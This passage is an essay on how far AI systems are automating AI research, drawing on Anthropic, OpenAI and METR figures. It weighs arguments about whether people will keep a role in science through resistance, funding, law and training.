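*When AI builds itself* gives an example of Amdahl's law. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic added to its main codebase, and human review of that code had become a bottleneck. Staff also had far more ideas than they could pursue. But the company has started to automate review too. When it ran an AI reviewer over old code, it found the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

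The company also tested how well models choose the next step in research, a judgement that people often expect to keep for themselves. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked models what they would have done next. The best model suggested a better step than the researcher 64 per cent of the time. In another 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time. A Claude model judged the answers in both tests. The results suggest that AI could already help researchers correct some mistakes but would make things worse if it replaced them at every step.

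Anthropic had Claude agents investigate whether a weaker AI model could supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent a week on the problem and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible scores. The agents closed 97 per cent, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the question and written the scoring rules. Their method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

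OpenAI made a similar announcement in September 2026. In *Research acceleration*, it said it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but that "people still set our research priorities". By both companies' accounts, people still choose the questions but have handed over much of the labour.

### Checking the laboratories' figures

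These companies were measuring themselves, and they have reasons both to impress investors and to reassure regulators. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that such measurements have no standard method and that having AI systems evaluate work done by AI is risky. In May 2026, METR (2026) also criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had used to assess the risks of automated research, judging that it provided little evidence, partly because its sample was small and its questions were too coarse.

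METR then spent almost three months examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded in November that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but was very uncertain about that share. Employees had estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave these answers little weight, partly because one person's speed-up is different from a whole company's.

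A twofold speed-up does not reveal how close research is to doing without people. The formula gives the same result if AI does half the work almost instantly, or if it helps people do 90 per cent of the work 2.25 times as fast. It would replace people in half the work in the first case, and might replace nobody in the second. METR's interviews fit the second case better, since staff said that research advanced mainly with AI's help rather than through fully autonomous contributions. They also saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. (This is only a rough comparison, because METR measured how fast the models improved, which also depends on computing power.)

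Outsiders also cannot fully check METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal by saying that the details could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

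In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low but, unlike the company, considers it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

### The sceptics' best case

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the strongest case that people will keep their role in research. They distinguish between inventing an AI method, building a product from it, and getting organisations to use it. The last step is usually slow. Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they first had to redesign their buildings and working methods. Where mistakes are dangerous, regulators and users add further delays by demanding evidence that a system is safe.

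Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of instructing and supervising AI systems, much as factory workers moved from making things by hand to controlling machines. They also argue that a poorly controlled system would make too many mistakes to be worth using, so companies would want people in charge for commercial reasons, even before any law required it.

This fits much of what has happened so far. Vaughan moved from calculation to programming, and Anthropic's engineers moved from writing code to reviewing it. When Anthropic studied how people use its coding tool, it found that workers who understood more about a problem got more good work out of the tool, so the tool was not a substitute for expertise.

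But much of the argument is about speed, and a slow move towards full automation would still end in full automation. AI may also learn to supervise, as Anthropic's automated code review shows. The delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe are probably shortest in AI research, because a company that invents a better research agent can start using it the same day.

In *The Death Of The Scientist*, the astrobiologist Sara Imari Walker argues that science needs scientists because a discovery becomes scientific knowledge only when people can share it, argue about it and agree on how to describe it. She compares this to the way a brain combines separate signals into one picture of the world. An AI system can make predictions using the concepts people have given it, but in her view people still have to recognise when those concepts are inadequate and agree on new ones.

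If Walker is right, a laboratory without people could not do science in her full sense. But that would give a company little reason to employ anyone, because a company that wants a better battery needs a recipe that works and might be content to buy something Walker would not call science. Musslick and colleagues argue that people ought always to be involved in deciding whether research serves social needs, because those needs change. That seems right, but gradual disempowerment is about what happens when people are no longer needed, whether or not they ought to be involved.

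### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly to scenarios of gradual disempowerment. He complains that they include plenty of feedback that worsens the problem and none that restrains it. In them, people lose their influence without organising or fighting, although new technology has often provoked both. The scenarios also assume that much the same thing will happen everywhere, although the European Union, China and the United States have very different laws and institutions. Jedlička sees many possible paths, and accepts that some could still end in disempowerment.

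His paper is about society in general, but scientists have resisted too. In 1974 the biologist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers to stop certain experiments on combining DNA from different organisms until they understood the risks. Researchers largely complied, though no law required them to, and the following year they agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California.

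The pause worked because nobody could do the experiments without trained biologists, and there were few enough of them to reach an agreement. If machines could have done the work, Berg would have had to persuade everyone who could pay for one. Jedlička's own examples raise the same difficulty. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and won limits on the use of AI while the studios still needed them. The Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, were less successful, and Jedlička concedes that the effects of such revolts were often short-lived.

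Jedlička is right that the scenarios leave out resistance, but resistance gets harder as people become easier to replace. His best reply is that people can anticipate this. He notes that the workers affected this time include many highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. They could use the influence they still have to secure laws and institutions that do not depend on anyone needing their work.

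### Funding, law and the use of results

If machines did all the research, people could still use existing laws and institutions to choose what to fund, forbid dangerous work and refuse to use the results.

Funders would probably steer research by dividing up computing power, as they now do by paying salaries. Their allocations could be easier to see than the choices of thousands of separate researchers. Mint reports, for example, that Anthropic devoted about 6 per cent of its computing for AI research to safety during one week in July 2026. A government could require companies to publish such figures, or set a minimum.

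But funders do not always want what the public wants. Jeannot describes the Genesis Mission, an American government programme that aims to double scientific productivity within ten years by putting AI agents at the centre of research. Jeannot argues that its priorities come from national security and industrial competition rather than from scientists. Kulveit and colleagues worry that a state that depended on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

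The law gives people some influence over research regardless of their skills. Drug companies need volunteers for clinical trials, and those volunteers could refuse to take part even if scientists had no work left. Courts in the United States and Britain have ruled that only a human can be named as the inventor on a patent, which gives companies a reason to keep someone closely involved. Mathematics needs no volunteers and its theorems generally cannot be patented, so neither requirement would do much to keep people in the field.

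People who buy and use the results of research can also influence it. For example, a company will not spend much on a treatment that no patient wants. This influence is likely to be weakest in AI research, where the main customer is an AI company that wants better AI. AI research is also the field closest to full automation.

Even if funders made good decisions, science would lose something if no researcher could go against them. Katalin Karikó kept working on messenger RNA at the University of Pennsylvania after funders turned her down and the university demoted her in 1995. Her research with Drew Weissman later made the main COVID-19 vaccines possible. A machine that worked only on approved projects would have stopped when the funding ended. But if research agents become cheap, someone like Karikó might be able to pursue an unpopular idea without a grant, at least until the work required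 a laboratory.

Funders and regulators would also need advisers who understood what the machines were doing. Jeannot fears that institutions will train fewer doctoral students if AI can do in hours what takes a student three years, leaving fewer people able to correct the AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues think the decline in training could begin before AI can do the work well enough, because students have less reason to train for a job they expect to disappear. A funder that wanted to overrule its AI system in 2050 would need people with years of research experience, and someone would have had to pay for that experience even though machines could already do the work more cheaply.
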